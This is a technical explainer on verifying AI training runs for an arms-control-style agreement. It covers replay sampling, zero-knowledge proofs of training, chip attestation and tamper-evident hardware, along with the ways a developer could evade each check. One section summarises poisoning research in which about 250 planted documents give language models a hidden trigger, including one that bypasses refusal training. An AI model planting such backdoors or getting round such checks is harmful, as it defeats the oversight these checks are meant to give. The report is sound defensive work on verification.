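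The sketch makes it practical to fingerprint the weights at every update. The attesting program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table of random numbers and hashes the result. If the sketch reduces a row of 1,000 weights to 10 numbers, Liu and Sharma prove that changing 10 or fewer of the weights always changes at least one of those numbers. A forger can leave all 10 numbers unchanged only by altering at least 11 weights.

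A developer could also hide forbidden documents in the training program rather than in the data batches. To prevent this, the system extracts the compiled program for one update, measures its size and records its hash.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1 per cent of updates replayed, the largest model took up to 19 per cent longer to train and used up to 11 per cent more memory. They also added undeclared text to training runs, removed declared text, and substituted one text for another. The system caught each kind of cheating almost every time when the amount of text involved was enough to corrupt a model, according to earlier research. The memorisation test from 2023 did not reliably catch additions.

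Those tests spread the corruptions evenly over the run, but a real cheater could bunch them together. The system also doesn't check the starting weights, so if they already contain forbidden knowledge, the record of later training will look clean. For a model trained from scratch, the parties can avoid this by generating the starting weights from an agreed seed.

The biggest assumption is that the developer can't tamper with the attesting program or steal its keys, even though the program runs on the developer's own computers. The current version relies on code scrambled to make it hard to take apart. Liu and Sharma did not carry out a full professional security audit, but they asked an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. That is weak evidence about what an intelligence agency could do with several months and physical control of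 the machines. Rival states would need to run the attesting program on hardware that both of them trusted.

The tests are also small. The 2-billion-weight model ran on two chips, and nobody knows whether the overhead would stay below 19 per cent on the thousands of chips that train a leading model. If it did, a run that costs $100 million in computing time would cost up to $19 million more.

### The chance of catching a false step

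Suppose a verifier replays each step with probability p, and k of the steps are false. If a replay always exposes a false step, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The length of the run makes no difference to this chance, though a longer run means more replays to pay for.

| False steps | Chance of detection, replaying 1% | Chance of detection, replaying 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
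| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 25 | 22% | 93% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 459 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Catching a single false step with 99 per cent probability would mean replaying 99 per cent of the run.

These figures are somewhat optimistic for Training Witnesses, where a replay compares only the sketch, the optimizer state and one random weight. If a forger found a change that altered neither the sketch nor the optimizer state, the replay would detect it only if the random weight was one of those changed. If the change affected one weight in 1,000, then at a 1 per cent replay rate the chance of catching one such step would be 1 in 100,000, and the chance of catching at least one of 250 such steps would be about 0.25 per cent. The mathematical guarantee has to cover this worst case, so it is much weaker than the table's figures.

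The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and Sharma tried to make a model with 100 million weights respond differently to chosen malicious text while keeping its sketch the same. The sketch detected every altered model they reported. The table is a fair guide only to ordinary cheating, because a more skilled and determined forger might avoid detection.

The developer must also get only one attempt. Otherwise, whenever a replay caught a false step, it could go back to the last checkpoint and try again until the replays missed its false steps. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier registers each run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Large runs often crash for innocent reasons, so an agreement would need a rule for resuming from a recorded state without drawing new random numbers for steps that the system had already checked.

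### When a few documents are enough

Random replay works badly if a developer can do harm with very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied data poisoning, the planting of documents in training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set. The planted documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally.

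A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were not protected by having over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in safety training. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

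One training step can take in many documents, so a developer can add 250 undeclared documents while falsifying fewer than 250 steps. If the developer adds one document to each of 250 steps, replaying 1 per cent of the steps has a 92 per cent chance of catching the change. At ten documents per step, only 25 steps are false and the chance drops to 22 per cent.

However, packing poisoned examples together may make the attack less efficient. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples to learn the behaviour when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that learning it takes a certain number of successive updates, but have not confirmed this. If such a minimum exists, a verifier could use it to decide how often to replay parts of the run.

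Teaching a model virology would probably take far more text than teaching it to write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. Suppose a developer secretly trained on 100,000 hazardous passages, at ten per step. That would make 10,000 false steps, and the chance that replaying a random 1 per cent of all steps would miss every one of them is practically zero. Random replay is therefore much better at showing that a developer kept a whole subject out of training than at ruling out a hidden trigger.

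Replay cannot detect poisoned documents that the developer includes in the official data set, because a developer that trains on them exactly as recorded will pass every replay. Whoever inspects the data has to find them. If one document in a million is poisoned, the inspector needs to sample about 3 million, as for the filter, and might not recognise a poisoned document in the sample.

### Why an honest replay may not match

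Two chips can run the same training step correctly and get slightly different answers, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips split long sums into parts and add them in different orders, so a replay on another model of chip rarely matches to the last digit. These small differences carry over into later steps.

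Comparing hashes therefore doesn't work here, so the verifier has to compare the weights themselves and allow some tolerance. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the replayed and recorded weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the ratio is small. Honest developers will fail the check if the tolerance is too strict, but if it is too loose, a dishonest developer can make small changes without failing.

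Training Witnesses largely avoids the problem by replaying each step on the machines that ran it. A verifier that distrusts those machines has to use its own, which may have different chips.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much honest replays differ. The system is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further). Before the job starts, someone runs a short stretch of honest training and replays it on ten types of chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The system compares gradients, because later parts of the update can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It also looks at the whole spread of differences, since a single average could hide a big change to a few numbers. The customer sets the boundary for acceptable differences at three times those seen in the honest replays.

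Su and colleagues tested the boundary against a provider that knows the rule and cheats as much as it allows, adding a small push towards a chosen wrong answer at each step. They compared the boundary with a simpler check, similar to Proof-of-Learning, that limits only the overall distance between the replayed and recorded weights. With replays 2,000 steps long, the attack changed all the targeted answers of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model under the simpler check and none under OVIG. The attack hardly affected ordinary benchmark scores, so testing the finished model would probably have missed it.

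OVIG saves evidence only at the ends of long intervals. In a modelled run of a million steps, saving it every 2,000 steps instead of at every step cut storage from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. Having five checkers each replay 5 per cent of the intervals added 14.3 per cent to the computation required. These figures are for fine-tuning about 25 million weights, a small part of the model.

Honest developers will sometimes fail a check. Before Su and colleagues widened the boundary, it rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest steps. When they reused a widened boundary with a different data set, the highest rejection rate was 1.1 per cent. At that rate, an honest developer facing 25 checks has about a 24 per cent chance of failing at least one, if failures are independent. An agreement should therefore treat a failed replay as a reason to check again, with boundaries measured for that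 run, before anyone alleges a violation.

Other parts of OVIG suit companies better than states. The provider pays a deposit, about $493 in the example with a 5 per cent replay rate, and loses it if it cheats. A fine is unlikely to deter a government seeking a military advantage. The system also requires most of the checkers to be honest and the provider to open its data to them. Two rival states would need most of the checkers to be neutral and acceptable to both, and they would need a way to keep the data secret.

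### Checking the filter and the safety training

In the invented agreement, the developer publishes a commitment to its filtered data before pretraining starts. If the commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, the inspector can check that every batch in the transcript contains only committed passages. The inspector also scores a random sample of the passages with the agreed classifier and generates the starting weights from the agreed seed. The inspector then replays randomly chosen parts of the run to test whether those passages produced the recorded weights. A developer that committed to the filtered data but trained on the original would have to falsify a large share of the steps, and would almost certainly be caught.

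Training Witnesses also records hashes of short stretches of text in each batch. An inspector with a list of known hazardous papers could search the record for them. The search finds only exact matches, so the classifier would still have to catch translations and paraphrases.

Safety training is shorter, so a verifier can replay a larger share of it. The draft clause requires 4,000 steps. At a 1 per cent replay rate, the verifier would check about 40 of them, and a developer that falsified 40 steps would escape detection two times out of three. At 10 per cent, the verifier would check about 400 and have a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer that falsified 44. The higher rate seems worth the extra compute, because a few poisoned examples can undermine a model's refusals.

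The training required by the clause uses reinforcement learning, so the transcript has to include the answers the model wrote during training and the reward for each. Replaying an update shows that the new weights follow from those answers and rewards, but not that the model wrote the answers or that the agreed grader scored them. A developer could insert answers written by its staff or use a more lenient grader. The inspector would therefore have to rerun the agreed grader on a sample of the answers and check that the answers came from the model.

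Rounding makes answers harder to check because it can change a word early on, and the rest of the answer may then change too. An honest developer could therefore fail a word-for-word comparison. The inspector could instead use the recorded weights to compute the probability of each word in the recorded answer. An answer full of very improbable words would be suspicious, although a developer could write false answers in the model's usual style. Liu and Sharma tested their system only on training updates, so somebody would have to build and test the check on answers before a safety-training clause could rely on it.

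Finally, the inspector should check that the released weights match the last entry in the transcript. If the developer had secretly trained the model further, the weights would not match. Replaying the declared run cannot, however, reveal a separate model that the developer trained without declaring it.

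## Can a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing data or methods?

A developer can do this in principle, but researchers have so far managed it only for small models and for small additions to larger ones. To replay part of a training run, a verifier needs the developer's data, code and weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer instead sends a file that proves a statement is true without revealing anything else. Nobody has produced such a proof for the pretraining of a leading model. Even a perfect proof would cover only claims that can be written as a computer program, such as "every document passed this filter", and not whether the filter is a good one.

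### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

Suppose a prover has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to convince a verifier of this without revealing the colouring. The prover swaps the colours at random, for instance by making every red country blue and every blue one red, and publishes a commitment to each country's colour. The verifier picks one border. The prover opens the commitments for the two countries that share it, and the verifier checks that their colours differ. They then repeat the process with a new random swap.

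An honest prover always passes, which is called completeness. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim almost always fails. If the colouring is invalid, at least one border is wrong, so on a map with 20 borders a cheat survives each round with a probability of at most 19/20. Its chance of surviving 200 rounds is at most

(19/20)^200 ≈ 0.000035

or about 1 in 28,500. The proof also keeps the colouring secret, because in each round the verifier sees only two different random colours, which it could have made up itself.

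Proofs about computations use the same idea. Software turns the calculation into equations between hidden numbers, and encodes the numbers so that even one error makes many of the verifier's possible checks fail. The prover can derive the verifier's choices from a hash of its own commitments, because it can't predict the hash before committing. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

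For a training run, the developer must prove, roughly, that it has data matching a given commitment, and that training on those data with the declared program turns the committed starting weights into the committed final weights. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, add that an ideal proof would be short, quick to check and practical to produce. The main obstacle is making the proof practical to produce.

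### Why training is harder to prove than an answer

The developer proves a single output by showing that the committed weights produce it from a given input. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that the fastest existing system, zkLLM, takes about 15 minutes to do this for a model with 13 billion weights.

Training repeats that calculation many thousands of times, each time with a backward pass, which computes the gradient, and an update to the weights. The proofs must show that each step starts from the weights and optimizer state that the previous step produced. The developer also has to show that it drew every batch from the committed data by the agreed rule. Otherwise it could leave documents out or choose a convenient order.

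Another difficulty is that proof systems add and multiply whole numbers exactly, while training uses rounded decimals, exponentials and square roots. Most systems therefore multiply every number by a fixed scale and round the result (with a scale of 2^14, 0.3 becomes 4,915), and they replace exponentials with lookup tables. As a result, the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one an ordinary training run performs.

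Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

### The first systems

In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues built a proof of training for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, a summary by team member Policharla (2024), presents regulation such as the EU AI Act as the motive.

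*zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. It has a special method for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It also combines the proofs of different layers and steps, so a computer doesn't have to work through them in training order. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it handled networks with tens of millions of weights.

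*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 4,000 steps in the invented safety-training clause would take 41 days, and VGG-11 is far smaller than any language model an agreement would cover.

*zkLLMPoT* avoids the problem by proving the result of a single evaluation of the finished model instead of proving the training steps. This takes 41 to 59 seconds, however long the training lasted. Because this is a form of outcome verification, a developer that trained on forbidden documents could get the same certificate, so the certificate would not show compliance with the data clause.

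### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning with small added parts the natural place to start, because most of the model stays fixed. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, built a pipeline for this, with five stages:

1. The developer publishes a Merkle root of its examples, each labelled with its source, licence and preprocessing. It also publishes a hash of the starting weights and a hash of the rules, which cover eligible data, quotas and training settings.
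2. A sampler picks each batch. In public mode, anyone with the seed can recompute the choice. In private mode, the developer proves that the examples belong to the committed set without saying which ones they are.
3. For every step, the developer proves that the batch was eligible and that the gradient, optimizer state and new weights follow from it, within a stated tolerance.
4. Software folds the step proofs together until one remains.
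5. The verifier checks that proof against the published hashes and the final weights.

The quotas are useful for an agreement. If each example is labelled with a category, the developer can prove that it drew no more than a set number from each category without revealing the examples. In one case study, the rule limited medical examples to 5 per cent, and an auditor confirmed compliance in under 200 milliseconds.

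The main restriction is that the pipeline trains only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. The developer freezes a table of weights W and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. Akgül and colleagues say that proving an update to all the weights still takes a lot of computation.

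Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8, with texts of 2,048 tokens, on a server with two to four high-end chips. Doubling the rank raised this to 31.2 seconds, and doubling the text length raised it to 40. Folding 10,000 step proofs together took 8.7 minutes on four chips. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds. The adjusted arithmetic raised perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2 to 3 per cent. The training data included 15,000 safety examples, and the model refused harmful requests about as well as one trained without proofs.

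These figures need an independent check before anyone relies on them. The description of the set-up lists the data, chips and adapter sizes but not the base model or its size, so the timings are hard to extend to other models. The step counts are also puzzling, because a single pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the reported timing for a pass covers 10,000. Another system, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds per LoRA step on a 13-billion-weight model, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

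The tolerance is another weakness, because a developer could push each update slightly in a forbidden direction without exceeding it. The proofs failed immediately when Akgül and colleagues injected sudden jumps in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, but a determined state would try something much subtler.

### A plan for pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs could verify a leading model's pretraining for 2 to 10 per cent of the cost of that pretraining. Their design saves money by proving only a random sample of the calculations, much as a verifier replays only a sample of training steps.

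Before training, the developer commits to its data, its starting weights and a full description of the training procedure. During the run, it publishes Merkle roots of six intermediate results from every layer of the model at every step. The verifier commits in advance to a secret seed that selects which steps and numbers to check, and reveals it only when the record is final, so the developer can't know the selection beforehand. The developer then reruns the selected calculations privately and proves that they match the published roots. The proof follows the chips' rounding rules, so it describes the calculation the chips ran.

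Unlike earlier proofs, the design also hides the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a proof of training normally reveals the method, because the public checking program contains it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead have a general-purpose checker read a description of the method as a secret input. The verifier sees only the description's hash and can infer little more than the number of layers and the model's approximate size. Since the verifier can't read the description, the developer also commits to public claims about it. For example, the developer might claim that training stayed within a computation limit, used no reinforcement learning, or kept the share of data flagged by a public classifier below a cap.

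The plan still needs dedicated hardware, because a developer that controlled all the evidence could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. The verifier therefore installs its own taps, which are passive devices that hash the traffic on the cables between servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer taps to special verification chips, which they expect to take six to ten years and to depend on a few manufacturers. As a stopgap, they would accept programmable network cards that sign their own records, although these are easier to subvert. Neither the taps nor the network cards capture traffic between chips inside one server.

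Most of this exists only on paper:

| Part of the plan | Status | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips give identical results on every run | Measured on eight chips with a 7-billion-weight model | Training is 1.6 to 8.2 per cent slower |
| Hashing intermediate results during training | Estimated | 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of training cost |
| Proving the sampled calculations | Estimated | About $326,000 for a $100 million run |
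| An openly designed network tap, fast enough for a large cluster | Not built | None |
| Proving a backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic | Not demonstrated, even for a language model with a million weights | None |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the last item the riskiest of their 13 open problems, and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, but this depends on solving problems that may be insoluble. The word "possible" in their title therefore describes an argument about feasibility.

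The $326,000 pays for only ten proofs of a complete step, plus 10,600 smaller checks that each cover part of one. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, the ten full proofs would have about a 10 per cent chance of catching one, and whether the smaller checks helped would depend on where in the step the developer had cheated. Proving 1,000 complete steps would almost certainly catch such a developer, but at about $14,000 each they would cost $14 million. In a run of 100,000 steps, that would cover only 1 per cent of them, so a small set of poisoned documents could go undetected, as it can with replay.

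The plan does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for each fragment of text. It could therefore be used to check compliance with the data clause for some models, but not with the safety-training clause.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design hosted by the AI safety research institute MIRI, also relies on network taps. It proposes examining the evidence on computers cut off from all networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative fallback if they mature. That order seems right for an agreement that has to work within a few years.

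### Committing first and answering questions later

A verifier may not know what to ask until after the training run. ZkAudit, a 2024 system, allows for questions that come later. The developer first publishes commitments to its data and weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that training on those data produced those weights. When an auditor later asks a question about the data or the model, the developer computes the answer privately and proves that it is correct. For example, an author could ask whether the developer had trained on a particular book. The system hides the data and the weights, but not the model's architecture.

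Two states could use a developer's commitment to its training data to check for dangers that scientists discover later. If a developer commits to its data in March and researchers realise in June that a certain virology paper is hazardous, an inspector could ask whether the data contain it. The developer could not remove the paper before answering. But each answer reveals something about the data, and a rival that asked about a million documents would learn a lot. An agreement would have to limit the number and type of questions.

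The first-stage proof scales poorly. *zkLLMPoT* lists ZkAudit among the systems whose overhead grows with every training step.

### Which clauses suit these proofs

The data clause is the best fit for this kind of proof. The classifier in the annex is a program, so a developer could prove that the classifier scored every passage in the committed data below 0.70, and that every training batch came from those data. To save money, the developer could prove the scores of only a random sample, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest.

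The developer can prove that the classifier misses only 2 per cent of the hazardous passages in the reference set. No proof of this kind can show that the classifier recognises dangerous biology, because people decided which passages to call hazardous. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish whether a computer ran a program from whether the program reflects what people wanted. Cryptography can be used to verify only that the computer ran the program.

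Safety training often relies on people to write or rank answers. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied computations that consult an outside source, such as a person or a laboratory experiment. They proved, in a standard theoretical model, that no zero-knowledge method works for all such computations, even if both parties can run for much longer than the computation. Efficient proofs become possible if the source signs each answer, so each person who ranks answers would need a signing key that the developer does not control. The signature would show who gave a ranking, but not whether the ranking was careful or honest.

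Unlike replaying a sample, a proof that covers every step links the agreed starting weights to the released ones without a gap. The developer therefore can't slip in a few undeclared updates, unless the changes are small enough to fit within the tolerance.

Keeping the training data secret also makes unexpected problems harder to find. An inspector who replays a run can read the data and might notice something odd that no rule covers. With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector learns only the results of checks already written in code. If the developer planted 250 poisoned documents in its official data and the classifier scored them as harmless, the proof would still be valid and nobody outside the company would see the documents.

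## Can the chips themselves vouch for what was run?

An AI chip can sign a report of the software it started with, and researchers have built systems that also sign records of the data a program read and the weights it produced. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. However, the signing keys are inside machines that the developer owns, and a chip company issues the certificates for them. This arrangement may satisfy the developer's customers or its own regulator, but a rival state has more to worry about, because the other side could tamper with its machines and pressure its chip makers.

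### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation and can sign a report of what it ran. Remote attestation is the procedure for checking such a report from a distance. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and *EnclaveX* (2026) describe how it works on NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip:

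1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into the chip. Each chip has a different key, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it.
2. When the chip starts, it measures its firmware (its built-in software) by computing hashes. It also creates an attestation key for signing reports, and signs the public half of that key with the identity key.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old report.
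4. The chip puts the random number and the measurements into a report and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's own root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of expected values.

If every check succeeds, the verifier has evidence that the machine started with approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, how current the list of expected values is, and trust in the chip maker.

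A matching hash only identifies a program, so the verifier also has to know what the program does. In the invented agreement, the annex already settles this for the classifier. The developer's training program is a trade secret, so experts from both states would have to approve it in a secure room before the run.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Confidential computing means running work inside trusted execution environments, so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. Training uses ordinary processors to manage the work and AI chips to do most of the arithmetic, so both need protection. Intel and AMD sell processors that isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). NVIDIA extended this protection to AI chips with the H100 generation. The ordinary processor's report covers the virtual machine's software, the AI chip's report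 covers its own firmware, and encryption protects data passing between the two chips.

This protection can now be used for jobs spread over several AI chips, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) said in April that it did not yet work for them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. The protection reduced performance by 10 to 13 per cent when training two models, with about 41 billion and 43 billion weights. Almost all of the loss came from encrypting traffic between the chips. When running finished models, the loss was only 1 to 3 per cent if the software was configured well. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they measured its speed without testing its security.

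Their test also left out traffic between servers, which a large training run depends on. NVIDIA advertises that its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection across a full rack of 72 AI chips, and VentureBeat calls it the first system to do so. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that leading developers typically train on more than 100,000 chips. That would take about 1,400 such racks, and the verifier would also need evidence about the connections between them.

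Developers with older chips could use a cheaper arrangement. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design that keeps the weights and the checking program inside a protected ordinary processor and sends the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected AI chip. The protected processor then recomputes a random share of the results. The design is meant for a kind of training that protects the privacy of people in the data. Its check is much like replay and, like replay, can miss cheating in only a few steps.

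### Signing for what happened during the run

A report made at launch covers the program as the machine loaded it. Training then continues for weeks, and the resulting model depends on the data the program reads during that time. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) calls the launch report a static attestation and argues that it is poor evidence about a finished model. The report typically leaves out the training data, which may not be available yet. A developer could load the approved training program, feed it the unfiltered documents, and get the same launch report as an honest developer.

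Guo and colleagues instead produce a signed record after each job:

record = Sign(k; H(code), H(inputs), H(outputs))

Here k is a signing key, and H is a hash function, as before. An auditor checks the signatures and links two records wherever the output of one job matches the input of another. For the invented agreement, the chain would look like this:

| Job | Inputs | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
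| Filtering | Raw data | Agreed classifier | Filtered data |
| Pretraining | Filtered data, starting weights | Approved training program | Pretrained weights |
| Safety training | Pretrained weights, agreed requests | Approved training program and grader | Final weights |

If the developer pretrained on the raw data, that data's hash would appear in the pretraining record, and the auditor would see that the run had bypassed the filter. As with a training transcript, the released weights would have to match the last output. The developer can attest a run of the agreed tests in a similar way. The auditor needs only the hashes, so the data can stay secret.

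Like a replay, these records can't rule out a separate, undeclared model. To rule one out, a verifier would have to account for the rest of the developer's computing capacity.

Guo and colleagues built their system for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. The largest model they tried was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained by four participants with one H100 each. The system slowed training by less than 12 per cent in every test. Running a filter for abusive text took 257 seconds per participant, which added about 2 per cent to the GPT-2 run. In a simulation with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds of training, an auditor needed 19 seconds to check all the records.

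The system also relies less on secrecy than most. Guo and colleagues propose an "exclave", which protects the computation from interference but lets the operator read everything in it. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. In an ordinary trusted execution environment, the protected program often holds keys in its memory, and anyone who copies one can impersonate the program. An exclave suits an agreement between states because a developer doesn't need to hide its own data from itself, and the verifier mainly needs to know that nobody altered the computation.

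Exclaves need a change to AMD's firmware that Guo and colleagues could not make, so they tested an imitation with somewhat weaker security. They also assume that nobody physically extracts the key from the security processor, because doing so takes a lot of money and expertise, but a hostile government may have both.

Other groups are working on similar records. *PAL*M* (2026) covers computation that moves between ordinary processors and AI chips. It tracks a data set through processing and training with a hash that doesn't depend on the order of the items, so the hash still works when training shuffles them. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) aims for finer detail, with proofs that individual operations ran inside a protected virtual machine.

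### Two systems that sign for training jobs

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, an early demonstration built by the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component found in most servers. As the computer starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and important system files. AICert then adds hashes of the training settings, the data and the finished weights, and produces a certificate that ties them together.

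AICert worked only for fine-tuning, with public data, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It used a virtual TPM, software that does the job of the physical component, so a verifier would also have to trust the cloud service. No third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet claim that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no back doors, but they also say that the project had not yet addressed how to detect poisoned data. The second statement is more reliable, because a poisoned file also has a valid hash.

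*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training service that needs no special hardware and produces a signed bill of materials for every job. The bill lists the settings, the software, and hashes of the data, starting model and results. Users can upload data and choose settings, but they can't run their own code. The service does the training and signs the bill, so users have no opportunity to falsify it.

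Producing a bill took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The test machine had a single consumer graphics card, and the service handles only simple classification and regression tasks. Leading developers write their own training programs and change them often, so the ban on custom code would burden them much more than the 0.4 seconds. The arrangement also depends on the operator, who holds the signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Rival states would need an operator that both of them controlled.

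### A separate processor that watches the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware designed from the start for states that distrust each other. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a smaller computer called a guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

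The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts for what the chip did. A receipt could contain hashes of the training data, so the developer could prove to an auditor which documents it had used. Other receipts could show the model's architecture or whether the developer had used reinforcement learning. The processors could combine thousands of receipts into one short statement, such as "this model was trained only on data from the audited set", without revealing the details.

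For the safety-training clause, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer might use receipts to show it trained a model in a particular way to follow a particular behavioural specification. They say that how to do this in practice, especially without revealing the method, is an open problem. Automatic checks also need a precise definition of what they are checking, and Petrie and colleagues expect some ideas of "safe" to lack one. In that case, an inspector might have to read the detailed receipts in a controlled room.

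Nobody has built a flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Ansari points out that the published designs don't specify how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the processor could be a separate piece of silicon in the chip's package or part of an existing piece, so adding it would probably mean waiting for a new generation of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that a related mechanism, a meter built into the chip, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. If work on a flexHEG began now and took as long, the hardware would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

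As a stopgap, Petrie and colleagues suggest custom network cards could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. This looks more useful for an agreement this decade, though the cards would monitor less of what happens inside the server.

### When the developer owns the chip

Companies designed confidential computing mainly to protect a customer's data from the cloud company that runs the machines. In an agreement between states, the developer owns the machines and wants the report to look good. With its government's help, the developer can keep the machines in a guarded building for years. Researchers with physical access have defeated commercial trusted execution environments. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's system is not meant to resist the most sophisticated physical attacks.

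Ansari rates 20 hardware-based ways to govern AI on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Attestation that builds on existing commercial hardware is rated near-term, which means it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Attestation that resists a state with physical access is one step lower, at "requires R&D". Physical inspection is currently deployable. So for the next few years, a rival state will be able to trust what the chips sign only if people protect the chips.

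Ansari argues that it may be enough for a break-in to leave traces, as with the seals and cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is more realistic than making the hardware impossible to break into, but the agreement would need strict rules for responding to a break-in. A developer that extracts a signing key can keep using it to produce false reports, so inspectors should cancel the key as soon as they find a broken seal and reject every report made since the last inspection. Large data centres also replace faulty chips all the time, so the developer should have to hand over each discarded chip with its seal intact.

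Open designs would help with a different worry, that the maker built in a back door. Gu and colleagues had to piece together how NVIDIA's protection works from patents, talks and experiments, because most of the relevant software is secret. An NVIDIA talk and the company's patents give different accounts of which component performs attestation. Gu and colleagues concluded that this makes no difference to security, since both components are inside the protected area, but a foreign government would want to know much more. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be fully open, perhaps based on existing public designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

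A published design does not guarantee that the factory followed it. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that experts take apart a sample of the finished components, and that an international body oversee the factories. If 1 per cent of the chips had a back door, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, though the experts would still have to recognise the back door.

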